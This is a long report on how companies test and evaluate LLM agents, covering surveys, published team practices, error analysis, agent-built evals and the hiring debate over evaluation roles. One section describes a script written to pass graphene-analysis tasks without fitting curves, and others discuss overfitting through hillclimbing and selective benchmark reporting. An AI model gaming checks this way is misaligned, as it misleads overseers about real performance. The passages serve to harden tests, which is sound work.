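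The second survey, by the research firm HFS and the software-testing company QualiZeal, covered 101 quality and technology leaders in the US. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports that 37% of the enterprises with generative AI in production had no named function accountable for its quality. That is only about 21 companies. The sponsors of both surveys also profit if readers conclude that they need help. Still, the two surveys had similar results, which suggest that many companies have not yet made anyone responsible for this work. Existing teams are the obvious candidates, so a company could assign the work without creating a new job.

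People with very different professional backgrounds evaluate LLM products. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how they do this work, included six research professionals, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing professionals. The researchers sought out a varied group, so these numbers don't show how common each background is.

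### Neglect or good sense

The low rates of formal testing could mean that companies are neglecting something they need, or that they have sensibly decided not to build tests while people check each result anyway. Pan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and think human checking could last as a deliberate part of the design. Their data partly support this, since about half of the agents served the company's own employees, who can spot and correct mistakes before they reach a customer.

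This reading doesn't fit every case. The provider of voice agents found standard test sets infeasible, and its agents talk at the speed of human conversation, so nobody can approve each reply before the customer hears it. The team lacked both safeguards because they were too difficult to put in place, not because it neglected them or chose to go without.

Checking every result also takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes each, checking 200 refunds a day takes a manager nearly seven hours, and checking 2,000 would take eight or nine full-time staff. Pogorelec reports that engineers already call the time they spend double-checking an agent's reasoning the "verification tax".

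Settling this would take a survey that shows whether the companies that don't evaluate are the same ones whose staff check every result. LangChain doesn't break down its 22.8% this way. Splunk's respondents suggest that teams often check results without measuring them. An engineer who double-checks every diagnosis will catch errors, but unless somebody counts them, the company won't know how often the agent is wrong or whether last week's update made it worse. Keeping count takes very little extra work when a person is already judging each result, so human checking is a poor reason not to do it.

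In the August survey described by Plumb, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already let some low-risk changes go live without human review. Automated tests are the only check before release for those changes, so human review can't excuse a lack of tests.

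## Reports from teams that built agent evaluations

Surveys can show how many companies test their agents, but not how they build the tests. A few teams have published accounts of how they built theirs, including the order of the steps and some of what went wrong. None of them built the same agent both with and without evaluations, so the accounts are better evidence of what the work involves than of how much it helps.

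### Anthropic: from complaints to test tasks

The Claude Code team began without evals and improved the product quickly using feedback from Anthropic's staff and outside users. Later they added evals for narrow behaviours such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the job needs. Anthropic has seen many teams follow the same course. Manual testing and intuition work well until users complain that the agent feels worse after a change and the team has no way to check whether it is.

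In January 2026, Anthropic recommended starting before that point, with 20 to 50 tasks. Developers can take them first from what they already check by hand before a release, then from the bug tracker and the support queue, beginning with the failures that matter most to users. Each task gets a reference solution, and each trial starts from a clean environment. For the refund agent, that means a fresh copy of the database. If the $45 refund from the first trial is still in the database, the second trial starts in the correct end state, and an agent that does nothing will pass.

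The tests for web search in Claude, which included some questions to look up and others to answer from memory, took longer to get right. The team went through many rounds of changes to the prompts and the eval to keep Claude from searching too often or too rarely, and it still adds examples as problems come up. When a suite changes along with the prompt, scores from different rounds aren't comparable unless someone reruns the old prompt on the new tasks.

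Claude Code's history shows how easily an eval suite can be one-sided. Anthropic had evals for concision by January, and in April it released the prompt instruction on message length that made the agent worse at coding. That instruction would probably have scored well on an eval that rewards short answers.

Anthropic also built tools for viewing transcripts, and its staff don't take a score at face value until someone has read some of them.

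### Descript and Bolt

Anthropic's article also describes two customers that started building evals at different times. Descript makes an agent that edits video, and its evals cover three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. For the refund agent, these might mean leaving other orders alone, refunding the kettle, and explaining the refund clearly. Descript's staff first graded results by hand, then moved to LLM judges, with criteria from the product team and occasional checks against human graders. The company now regularly runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

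Bolt's app-building agent already had many users when the team began its evals. In three months, the team built a system that runs the agent and grades its work using static analysis of the code, browser agents that try out the finished apps, and LLM judges that score behaviour such as whether the agent followed instructions.

Anthropic doesn't report how many people worked on Bolt's system during those three months, or which faults the system has caught since. Anthropic claims that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible, and many companies in VentureBeat's survey did need weeks after a change of model, but VentureBeat didn't compare companies that had evals with those that didn't.

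### Who writes the tasks and who runs them

At Anthropic, dedicated teams handle the evaluation infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts contribute most of the tasks, because the company believes the people closest to users know best what success means. It encourages product managers, customer success managers and even salespeople to submit tasks, and Claude Code writes the files for them. Writing a task also exposes disagreements early. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in an unusual case, such as when a shop's customer complains on day 31 that a kettle arrived broken. The shop has to decide how the agent should respond before anyone can write the grader.

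Emrick Donadei, an engineer at Google DeepMind, is due to speak on the same problem later in December. In the abstract, QCon AI's *Agent Evals Your Whole Org Can Write and Keep Running* (2026), Donadei promises a format that lets a subject expert write an eval without an engineer. The file leaves out the model and the judge, which the engineer chooses at each run, so the expert's eval can still be used when the model changes. Donadei calls the upkeep "toil" and warns that the practice has to be able to continue without the engineer who set it up.

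Infrastructure is easier to share between companies. Engineers at the advertising company Criteo began with small, separate evaluation pipelines, then found they needed common metrics and methods because so many of them were working on agents. They adopted Langfuse, an open-source platform, instead of building their own. Teams can also rent the computers. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, notes that a long agent benchmark usually takes a workstation, several API keys and a laptop left on for a day, then describes running one entirely on Hugging Face's servers.

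A small shop could therefore manage without an infrastructure team like Anthropic's, but it can't buy the tasks, because they depend on its own refund policy.

### Imprint's tests on each code change

Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes an agent used inside Imprint, a credit card company. Whenever an engineer proposes a change to the agent's code, automatic checks look for style errors, mismatched data types and broken functions. None of them tests a whole workflow, and a prompt can work badly even when all the code around it is correct. Larson's team added an eval pipeline that runs on each proposed change along with the other checks.

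The team copied most of the design from Sierra, whose customer-service agents Imprint also uses. Each eval has an opening prompt, some facts about the situation and criteria for success. Sierra gives every tool a real version and a mock version that returns prepared data, so a test can search a knowledge base without calling the live one. An LLM judges subjective criteria such as friendliness. For objective criteria, Sierra's code tags a conversation with labels such as "login-successful". Imprint's workflows consist mostly of prompts, so its team instead checks which tools the agent did or didn't call.

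The results disappointed Larson. They are informative when all the evals pass or all fail, but most runs fall in between. Larson attributes this to carelessly written eval prompts and mock data, and to the agent's reliance on prompts where ordinary code would behave more predictably. Engineers therefore use the results as a guide, and a failed eval doesn't block a change. Larson doesn't name a particular bug the pipeline has caught.

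Even a sound test suite gives mixed results. If an unchanged agent passes each of 20 tasks 90% of the time, all 20 will pass in only 12% of runs.

Larson reluctantly suggests retrying failed evals and accepting any that pass "at least once in three tries", so that the suite could block bad changes. This rule, known as pass@3, would hide real damage. If a bad prompt lowered the success rate on each of the suite's 20 tasks from 90% to 70%, all of them would still pass within three tries 58% of the time. The team could instead run each task once and block the change if five or more fail. That rule would stop about 4% of harmless changes and let the bad prompt through only 24% of the time.

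Other teams outside the AI laboratories also found that their usual methods didn't work well for agents. *Eval-driven development* (Dawson, 2026) describes an evaluation framework that a team at the software company Red Hat built for an IT self-service agent, because existing test frameworks don't work well with variable behaviour. Dawson credits the framework with letting the team make changes quickly. *Stop Vibe-Checking Your AI Agent* (Pais, 2026) describes a first pipeline for a single agent and admits to getting two results wrong.

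### Reading transcripts before writing graders

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a course on evals, and they think many teams write graders too soon. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), they recommend beginning with error analysis, a procedure adapted from qualitative research:

1. Collect transcripts of real use.
2. Have someone who knows the business read them and note the first thing that goes wrong in each.
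3. Group similar notes into kinds of failure, and count each kind.
4. Read more transcripts until no new kinds appear, which usually takes at least 100.

Only then does the team decide which failures deserve a grader. Reviewers note the first failure because an early error often causes the later ones. Suppose the shop's support manager reads ten of the refund agent's transcripts:

| Transcript | First thing that goes wrong | Step | How the trial ends |
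|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts a surname as proof of identity | 1. Identify the customer | Pays the wrong person |
| 2 | Nothing | – | Correct refund |
| 3 | Opens the newer of two orders, which has no kettle in it | 2. Look up the order | Refuses the refund |
| 4 | Opens the newer of two orders, for a toaster | 2. Look up the order | Refunds the toaster |
| 5 | Opens last year's order for the same kettle | 2. Look up the order | Refuses the refund as too late |
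| 6 | Nothing | – | Correct refund |
| 7 | Applies the rule for opened goods to broken ones | 3. Read the policy | Refuses the refund |
| 8 | Ignores an error from the payment tool | 4. Issue the refund | Tells the customer the money is on its way |
| 9 | Opens an order for a dearer kettle | 2. Look up the order | Refunds $60 instead of $45 |
| 10 | Nothing | – | Correctly refuses a late return |

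Four of the seven failures begin at step 2, where the agent opens the wrong order for a customer who has several. An engineer who grouped the failures by how they ended would have found three wrongful refusals and probably rewritten the policy instructions, although only transcript 7 went wrong on policy. It would be better to have the agent ask which order the customer means.

Some of these faults don't need a separate eval. A programmer can make the order tool require more than a surname, and Husain and Shankar would just fix that kind of bug. A line of code can check whether the agent chose the right order by comparing its order number with the one in the task. Husain and Shankar would build an LLM judge only for a failure that justifies the effort of checking the judge's verdicts against people's. But their counts measure how often a failure occurs, not how much harm it does, so the shop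 should probably deal with transcript 1 first, even though it is the only one of its kind.

Ten transcripts are also too few to rely on. With four failures in ten, the true share of conversations that go wrong at step 2 could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A kind of failure that affects 5% of conversations has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten transcripts, but less than a 1% chance of not appearing in 100.

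For an agent with no users yet, Husain and Shankar suggest inventing requests systematically. The shop would list a few ways complaints differ, such as the problem, the customer's mood and the number of open orders. Someone would write 20 combinations by hand, have a model add more, and use a separate prompt to turn each combination into a customer's message. They warn that models produce generic requests without this structure.

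Husain and Shankar prefer to have a single expert, a "benevolent dictator", decide what counts as good. One expert works faster than a committee and labels more consistently, but the shop would not discover that its two support managers disagree. Anthropic's two-expert standard would expose that disagreement. Husain and Shankar also prefer a plain pass or fail to a score from 1 to 5, because graders differ over what separates a 3 from a 4 and often choose the middle of the scale.

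They advise reading at least 100 new transcripts every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. If each takes five minutes, the reading adds up to about a day's work per cycle plus one or two hours a week, which is much less than a full-time job. In their own projects, though, they spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation together. They regard this work as a normal part of development, like debugging.

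### Should the test come before the feature?

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes evals for abilities the agent doesn't yet have, then improves the agent until it passes them. Husain and Shankar advise against this in most cases. They think nobody can predict how a language model will fail, so a team that writes its evals first will waste effort on errors that never happen.

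The disagreement is partly about which failures a team can foresee. The shop knows before it builds anything that the agent must not pay the wrong person, so it can write that test on the first day. It would be much less likely to guess that the agent would mishandle customers with two orders. Unlike the shop, Anthropic also builds some features because it expects models to be able to support them within a few months. With a suite of tasks that today's model fails, Anthropic can see at once when a new model can do them.

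### Agents that do the evaluation work

In September 2026 Anthropic released commands that hand much of this work to its coding agent. In *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, Martin (2026) explains that the first command has Claude interview the developer and build an eval inside the application's code. Claude looks for test inputs in production transcripts, then in bug reports and support tickets. Next it asks for five to ten cases written by hand, and only then does it invent cases from the code. It shows every input and waits for approval, then proposes the cheapest grader that fits the output. An LLM judge should be a different model from the one being tested.

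The second command improves the application against the eval one change at a time, which engineers call hillclimbing. Claude keeps some examples out of this process to catch overfitting, where changes raise the score on the tasks used for tuning but not on new ones. This check is essential when an agent can try dozens of changes. Suppose the refund agent passes each of 50 tasks 80% of the time, and Claude tries 20 prompt changes that make no difference. The best of the 20 will score about 90% by luck alone, but only about 80% on new tasks.

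Martin also warns against choosing tasks only because today's model fails them. Models have different weak spots, so a suite built this way tests for one model's weaknesses, and another model may score higher without being better at the job. Martin would include a hard task only if a person can explain why it is hard. Failures from production still belong in the suite, but real traffic alone may be too easy, because users tend to ask for what they expect to work.

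Two days later, Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, reported on a livestreamed trial in which he and Isaac Flath gave the tool conversations from an assistant for people renting apartments. Claude proposed several possible failures and asked them to pick one before they had read any of the conversations. They chose the one it recommended, which concerned the rules for transferring a call. Claude then asked them to check labels by reading long conversations in a text file and typing corrections into a chat window. The grader it built passed a call only if four separate rules held, so a drop in the score would not have shown which rule the assistant was breaking. Three of the four rules could have been checked with code alone.

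Still, Husain had never seen a tool find so many real problems in a single pass. Husain's conclusion was to "hold off for now". The tool's developer promised changes, so some of these complaints may already be out of date. Husain sells a course on evals and publishes a rival set of instructions for coding agents, but the trial is one of the few tests of such a tool by someone who didn't build it.

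Parahelp, which makes customer-support agents, may want to go further. Its chief executive, Anker Bach Ryhl, gave a talk called *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets* at Anthropic's developer conference in May 2026 (Ryhl, 2026). The published abstract argues that current methods are inadequate for agents that work for hours on complex tasks, and promises evals that Claude Code can use for hillclimbing. It doesn't define an "evaluation engineer", but the title suggests an agent that would do the evaluation instead of a fixed set of tests.

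Such an agent could investigate what happened, which could be useful for long tasks where the person writing a test can't foresee every acceptable result. But the abstract gives no results, and an agent that judges other agents is itself an LLM judge, with more ways to be wrong. The shop would still have to check its verdicts against the support manager's. Similarly, Anthropic's commands save people from writing test cases and code, but people still have to decide which failures matter and whether the labels are right.

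### Trying to pass without doing the work

Hugging Face's guide, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), advises teams to reuse public tasks and tools and to focus on expert knowledge and on checking the test. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary, describes the guide's main example. A physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse how graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, scatters laser light. The agent has to fit curves to the signal's peaks and calculate a ratio that indicates how many defects the sheet has. The example adapts a task from Terminal-Bench and has eight artificial signals.

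Before running any model, the team behind the guide wrote a script to cheat on the tasks. The script read off the peak heights without fitting any curves, and it got the expected ratio on all eight. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so the team added checks on the fitted values for each peak.

The team then ran the models three times on each task. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its 24 trials. The transcripts showed that it had produced no results file in 11 of them and had fitted the peaks wrongly in the other two. From the score alone, a team might have concluded that the model was bad at physics and chosen another, when the first thing to investigate was why the files were missing. Eight artificial signals are far too few to rank models, but they were enough to find both problems.

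Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* (2026) offers another way to make failures informative. In an invented test, an agent has to order a large iced latte for under $8, ready by nine o'clock. One café has no ice, another lists the drink at $7.50 but charges $9.27 with tax and tip, and a third can't have it ready until 9:20, so each wrong order shows which requirement the agent missed. The shop could build a similar task from its ten transcripts by giving a customer two other orders, one without a kettle and one from last year.

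Teams that maintain a public evaluation also have to decide whether to publish its tasks, since models may train on published tasks and outsiders can't check hidden ones. Ghosh and colleagues suggest protecting the test questions but publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the design. One study they cite found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one source.

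### What the teams leave out

The accounts agree on a good deal, but they are not independent of one another. Anthropic, Husain and Shankar, and Hugging Face all insist on reading transcripts, and most of the teams borrowed their infrastructure and wrote their own tasks. However, Martin's advice repeats parts of Anthropic's earlier article, including the two-expert rule. Larson's design comes from Sierra, and Anthropic names Sierra and Bolt among the customers and partners it learned from.

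Successful teams are also more likely to publish. A company that spent three months on evals and then dropped them has little reason to write about it, so nobody knows how common that is. Many of the writers benefit if others follow their advice. Anthropic sells the models that run the agents and the judges, Vercel rents out the environments where the tests run, and Hugging Face hosts evaluations. Husain and Shankar's guide advertises a discount on their course. Larson has no evaluation product to sell, and gives one of the least enthusiastic accounts.

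Few of the teams publish costs. The closest figures are for the time spent on Bolt's system and on Husain and Shankar's projects. Measured benefits are just as rare, but Donadei's abstract compares an agent's results on the same work with and without a set of written instructions. The instructions raised the pass rate from 33% to 100% and cut the time from 61 seconds to 42. However, the abstract doesn't give the number of trials, and one success in three would produce a 33% pass rate.

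A company with several product teams could produce better evidence by first introducing evals in some randomly chosen teams, then comparing how many failures reach customers from teams with and without evals.

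## Job advertisements and the dispute over a separate role

Teams that don't publish the cost of their evaluation work still have to describe the work when they hire someone to do it. A job advertisement lists the duties an employer is willing to pay for, but it can't show what the new employee ends up doing or whether the company hires anyone.

### Four advertisements from two laboratories

The job closest to testing a refund agent is OpenAI's *Backend Software Engineer (Evals)*, on the team that automates the company's customer support. The engineer builds pipelines that measure the quality of that support, monitors it for regressions and drift (a gradual change in behaviour), and maintains "golden" datasets (test cases with trusted answers). OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* is on the team that trains the company's agents. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model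 Evaluations* also concerns models in training, while its *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* concerns an agent that investigates misuse of AI.

| Job | What the person evaluates | Main duties | Skills the employer wants | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, backend engineer | A product agent | Eval pipelines, regression and drift monitoring, golden datasets, backend services | Four years of backend engineering; experience with agents and production evals | $266,000–$445,000 |
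| OpenAI, frontier evals | Models in training | Training environments and evals; research on how much eval results vary; automated study of model behaviour | A strong grounding in machine learning, software, statistics or a related field; hands-on work with models | $205,000–$380,000 |
| Anthropic, model evaluations | Models in training | The company's evaluation platform; evals that run during training; automatic detection of regressions | Experience of evaluating models; technical leadership; experimental design and statistical analysis | $300,000–$405,000 |
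| Anthropic, safeguards evals | A safety system | Datasets of real abuse; tests that run after every change to the agent, prompt or model | Python, data pipelines and data analysis; knowledge of how agents fail | $320,000–$485,000 |

The two jobs evaluating models in training exist only at companies that train models, so counting every advertisement with "evals" in the title would overstate the demand for people who test products.

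Only two of the seven duties in OpenAI's support job are about evals. The rest are mostly ordinary backend work, such as building services and moving data between systems. OpenAI doesn't ask for statistics, and expects the engineer to design evals with its data scientists and researchers. So OpenAI has divided the skills among several people for the product most like the refund agent, instead of looking for one person with all of them.

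Anthropic's advertisement for the safeguards job lists experience with agent evaluation frameworks as "nice to have", so the company evidently expects a good engineer with some knowledge of agents to learn the rest. This is evidence that evaluating agents is not a skill only specialists have. The duties are still good evidence that the work is permanent, because somebody has to keep the tests useful as the agent improves. The engineer also builds tools that let policy experts write and run evals themselves, which fits how Anthropic generally divides work between infrastructure teams and subject experts.

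The advertisement for the model evaluations job comes closest to describing a distinct profession. Anthropic wants a combination of skills that few software engineers have. It asks for both systems engineering and experimental design, and would welcome a background in psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities with tests.

### The same work under other titles

Smaller companies also advertise for specialists. Docket AI wants an "AI Evals Engineer" to manage its test sets, run regression suites on code changes, and use the results to inform release decisions. Distyl AI offers $150,000 to $250,000 for an "AI Engineer, Evaluation" who can turn experts' judgments into test cases and graders. The job requires travel 10% to 50% of the time, which suggests that the experts work for Distyl's clients.

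A similar title can describe a different job. Braintrust's *Eval Engineer* compares new models and agents on real tasks and publishes the results for developers. Braintrust sells evaluation software and describes the role as partly "technical storytelling", so the job is to some extent marketing.

Conversely, a job with a general title can involve a lot of evaluation. Mastra's *AI Engineer*, advertised in October 2026, will run benchmarks on the company's open-source framework for building agents, investigate where it does badly and improve it. The engineer will also build features that help other developers evaluate their agents. Mastra wants someone who has put agents into production and made them more accurate, and it counts evaluation as part of that experience.

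Companies are also hiring managers for evaluation work. David AI's *Technical Product Manager, Evals* pays $145,000 to $225,000 to run a product that other companies use to test voice models. David AI expects the manager to build the first version of new features. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations* pays $290,000 to $365,000 to coordinate evals before a model's launch and track which ones are ready and which still need scores from older models.

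### Nobody has a sound count

These advertisements show that separate evaluation jobs exist, but not how common they are. There seems to be no reliable published count of evaluation roles for 2025 or 2026, though several organisations have counted related things.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* | US postings for people who build AI systems, 2025 | 331,445, or about 0.8% of all postings |
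| CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* | US postings for AI engineers on LinkedIn, 2023–2025 | 75,000 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Postings on Indeed that mention AI, end of 2025 | 4.2% |
| LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* | Growth over a year in roles for forward-deployed engineers, who fit AI into a company's workflows | More than fifteenfold |

Forward-deployed engineers are easier to count because employers have largely agreed on what to call them. Seven of the engineering jobs above have "eval" or "evaluation" in their titles, but no two of those titles are the same. A search for any one of them would miss the other six jobs, as well as Mastra's.

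Reading the duties in each posting would work better than searching titles. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trained a program to do this for AI development as a whole. It classified only 52% of data scientist postings as AI development, so titles can be misleading. But a similar program would need to be extremely accurate to count a rare role. Suppose 1% of the 331,445 postings were for evaluation specialists, and the program found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would count about 6,600 postings, twice the true number. Someone would also have to decide whether to count a job like OpenAI's, in which two of the seven duties involve evaluation.

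The closest academic comparison is *Prompt Engineer*, for which Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) searched LinkedIn in 60 countries on one day in April 2025 for that exact job title and four established data and AI jobs. They report that only 72 of 20,662 postings were for prompt engineers. (Their figures for the five jobs add up to 22,608, but the share is about 0.3% either way.) Employers hiring prompt engineers wanted a different mix of skills from the others, but because there were so few postings, Vu and Oppenlaender consider prompt engineering a distinct skill rather than a profession.

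Their results also suggest that the skill moved into other jobs. Prompt engineering appears 47 times in the advertisements for prompt engineers and 285 times in those for the other four jobs. They left out AI engineers because employers use that title for such varied work, but AI engineers may now do most of the prompt engineering. Alexey on Data's *What 1,000+ Job Descriptions Reveal About the AI Engineer Role in 2026* found prompt engineering in 29.1% of advertisements for AI engineers in five European and American cities.

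The same analysis defines an AI engineer as someone responsible for the design, evaluation and operation of systems built on large models. Only 4.5% of the advertisements it examined name evaluation as a skill, but that figure may leave out the testing of agents because it comes from a list of traditional machine-learning skills that also includes model training. In an interview with CBS News, LinkedIn's Kory Kantenga also described evaluating and updating models as part of an AI engineer's job.

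Vu and Oppenlaender mention that in July 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, advertised for a "Senior Prompt Engineer" on its evaluations team. The job involved drawing out what models could do and improving the scaffolds around them. An employer would probably give the same work a different title today.

Press reports suggest that many companies are organising the work without hiring for it. Yasmeen Ahmad of Google Cloud says in CIO.com's *New IT roles emerge to tackle AI evaluation* (2026) that evaluation teams have begun to form in recent months. Maksim Hodar, chief information officer of the software developer Innowise, has seen companies assemble them from data architects, security officers and compliance staff. Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft, thinks the work is emerging more as a capability than as formal job titles. Ramos's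 team has an AI operations lead, an agent engineer and a systems lead, but nobody with "evaluation" in their title.

Vendors' career guides are weaker evidence. Galileo's *How to Become an AI Agent Evaluation Engineer* describes a specialised role that combines security testing, machine learning and reliability work. Galileo sells tools for evaluating agents, so it benefits if companies hire people who need them.

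### The case for a specialist

One reason to hire a specialist is the unusual mix of skills the work requires. An evaluator needs statistics to decide whether a drop from nine successes in ten to eight in ten is a regression, and infrastructure skills to run thousands of trials in clean environments. A small company may find it easier to hire one person with both skills than to borrow time from two departments.

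The need for a clear owner is a stronger reason for a separate role. *The Agentic Enterprise*, a self-published book, compares an "evals lead" to a director of quality assurance and warns that without one, engineers run a few tests before release and then forget about them. This fits the surveys in which more than a third of companies had not decided who was responsible for an agent's quality. But owning evaluation need not be a full-time job. TianPan.co's *Hiring for AI Roles That Have No Career Ladder Yet* (2026) suggests that many new AI roles can begin as an extra responsibility for an existing engineer, perhaps for two quarters, provided somebody owns the work.

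Whether the work then becomes a full-time job depends partly on how many agents a company has. Under the reading schedule that Husain and Shankar recommend, at five minutes a transcript, the shop would spend about four hours a week reading its refund agent's transcripts, or a tenth of a full-time job. With ten agents of similar size, reading would fill one person's week and leave no time to write tasks or check judges.

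Another argument for a separate role is independence. An engineer who has spent a week on a new prompt wants it to pass, and may look harder for faults in the grader if the prompt fails. They may also have overlooked the same problem in both the prompt and the test. LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Montreal, has advertised on the *Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* for a director to lead an "independent AI evaluations function". The case for independence is strongest where the results affect people outside the company, as with claims about a model's safety.

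Anthropic's programme manager job illustrates the conflict of interest. The manager must make sure that published statistics are honest and accurate, but also tracks which evals qualify for use in marketing, partly on the basis of state-of-the-art performance. If the company tends to choose tests on which its model leads, the published scores could all be correct and still give a flattering picture of the model.

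An independent evaluator in another department, however, would hear about a prompt change later and know less about its purpose. Google embeds its evaluators with the engineers who build the agents, and Ahmad values the fast feedback. The shop could get some independence and some of that fast feedback without hiring anyone if its engineers wrote and ran most of the tests and the support manager kept a few dozen tasks that the engineers aren't allowed to see.

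### The case for leaving it with the builders

Husain and Shankar compare evaluation to debugging and don't think it should have its own budget line. They suggest that, at minimum, one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. This allows about a minute per output, which suits short answers better than long agent transcripts, but a developer can start right away.

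If developers can learn evaluation quickly, there is less need for a specialist. Husain reports that his course with Shankar has had more than 5,000 students from over 500 companies. Attendance doesn't show that the students learned to evaluate well, and Husain and Shankar profit from the idea that engineers and product managers can and should learn it. Still, the numbers suggest that companies are teaching evaluation to people in existing jobs.

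Another objection to a separate role is that only people who know the product can define success. In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain calls evals "the number one most important new skill for product managers". Ramos points out that companies often don't understand their own workflows, and no grader can make up for that. An outside specialist wouldn't know how the shop wants to handle a complaint on day 31, but could at least notice that the shop has no rule for it.

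In the same interview, the host mentions hearing that Claude Code was built without evals and asks whether anybody needs them at all. The Claude Code team did start without evals but added them later.

The most radical objection to a separate role is that agents will do the evaluation themselves, as Parahelp's chief executive proposes. Some advertisements already suggest a move towards this. OpenAI wants its frontier researchers to "build self-improvement loops to automate model understanding", and Mastra is building automatic evals into its framework. Vu and Oppenlaender expect that demand for prompt engineers has fallen since 2025 because agents increasingly write and refine their own prompts.

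Husain and Shankar think evaluation will outlast prompt-writing tricks, because even a perfect model could solve the wrong problem, and people often discover what they want only when they see its output. In March 2026 Husain argued that models could not look at the data for you. That already seems too strong, since the Anthropic tool he tried in September found more real problems in one pass than any tool he had seen before. Somebody still had to choose which problems mattered, but that could be the support manager.

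### Does the work belong to data scientists?

Husain's March essay, *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, argues that evaluation is an old job under new names. When companies could rent models instead of training them, many data scientists feared that nobody needed them. Husain replies that training was never most of their work, and matches each part of evaluation to something they already do:

| Evaluating an agent | What data scientists call it |
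|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and sorting the failures | Exploratory data analysis |
| Checking an LLM judge against human labels | Model evaluation |
| Building test sets that represent real use | Experimental design |
| Having experts label outputs | Data collection |
| Monitoring the product after release | Production machine learning |

Husain complains that teams without this training usually report a judge's overall accuracy, which can hide its failure to catch rare mistakes.

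*Does GenAI "belong" to data scientists?* (Hetzel, 2026) argues that it should not belong to them exclusively. Hetzel works for Braintrust, which sells to any team that builds agents. He grants that data scientists understand the risks of models and test them rigorously, but he has seen some of them focus so much on familiar measures from traditional machine learning that they overlook whether the agent does its job. Product engineers are used to building on other companies' services, and a large agent spread over several machines is a systems problem as much as a statistical one. Hetzel would still keep data scientists on the team, above all to check LLM judges against labelled examples.

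Husain and Hetzel agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want domain experts to label the data and reject generic measures, and what Hetzel considers the best use for data scientists is one of Husain's main examples. They differ over who should lead. When an audience member asked why a company should start with which team owns the technology rather than with the problem it wants to solve, Hetzel agreed that an agent is a product built by a mixed team.

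A commenter on a Hacker News thread about Husain's essay agreed that his practices were good but doubted that they would let the data science profession thrive. The commenter argued that employers had valued data scientists largely because they built models that made money, and that much of the credit for that now goes to the companies that provide the models. If the commenter is right, companies could badly need the skill and still not create many jobs for it.

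### Testers and reliability engineers

Software companies have faced this choice before. Microsoft long employed many engineers to write automated tests for other people's code. From about 2014 it merged many of these jobs into ordinary development, so that whoever wrote a feature also tested it. The company was releasing software more often, and handing each change to a separate group slowed it down. Google had required its web server engineers to submit tests with their own changes since 2005, though it also kept specialists to build test infrastructure.

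Running live services did become a separate engineering role. Google formed its first site reliability team in 2003, under Ben Treynor Sloss, to have software engineers automate work that system administrators had done by hand. Many large companies copied the role. It lasted partly because a live service always needs someone on call, and because one team can look after infrastructure that many products share. In smaller companies, developers often do this work themselves.

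Writing tasks for a refund agent resembles the testing that Microsoft gave back to its developers, because it requires knowing the product and keeping up with every change. Maintaining the environments, judges and transcript records is more like reliability work. *The Agentic Enterprise* compares the role to that of a quality director, but this supports a separate role less than its author intends, because many companies later moved testing back to developers.

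Agents are also harder to measure than the systems in either precedent. Software tests usually have a clear pass or fail result. Reliability engineers often work with an "error budget". If a service promises to answer 99.9% of requests, they can tolerate failures in the other 0.1%, and they slow down releases when failures exceed it. Software can count those failures automatically. If the shop allowed its agent to get 1% of 6,000 monthly refunds wrong, its budget would be 60 mistakes, but someone would have to find them. Suppose the support manager checked 300 refunds at random and found three mistakes. The true total could be anywhere from about 12 to 173, so the shop wouldn't know whether it had stayed within its budget.
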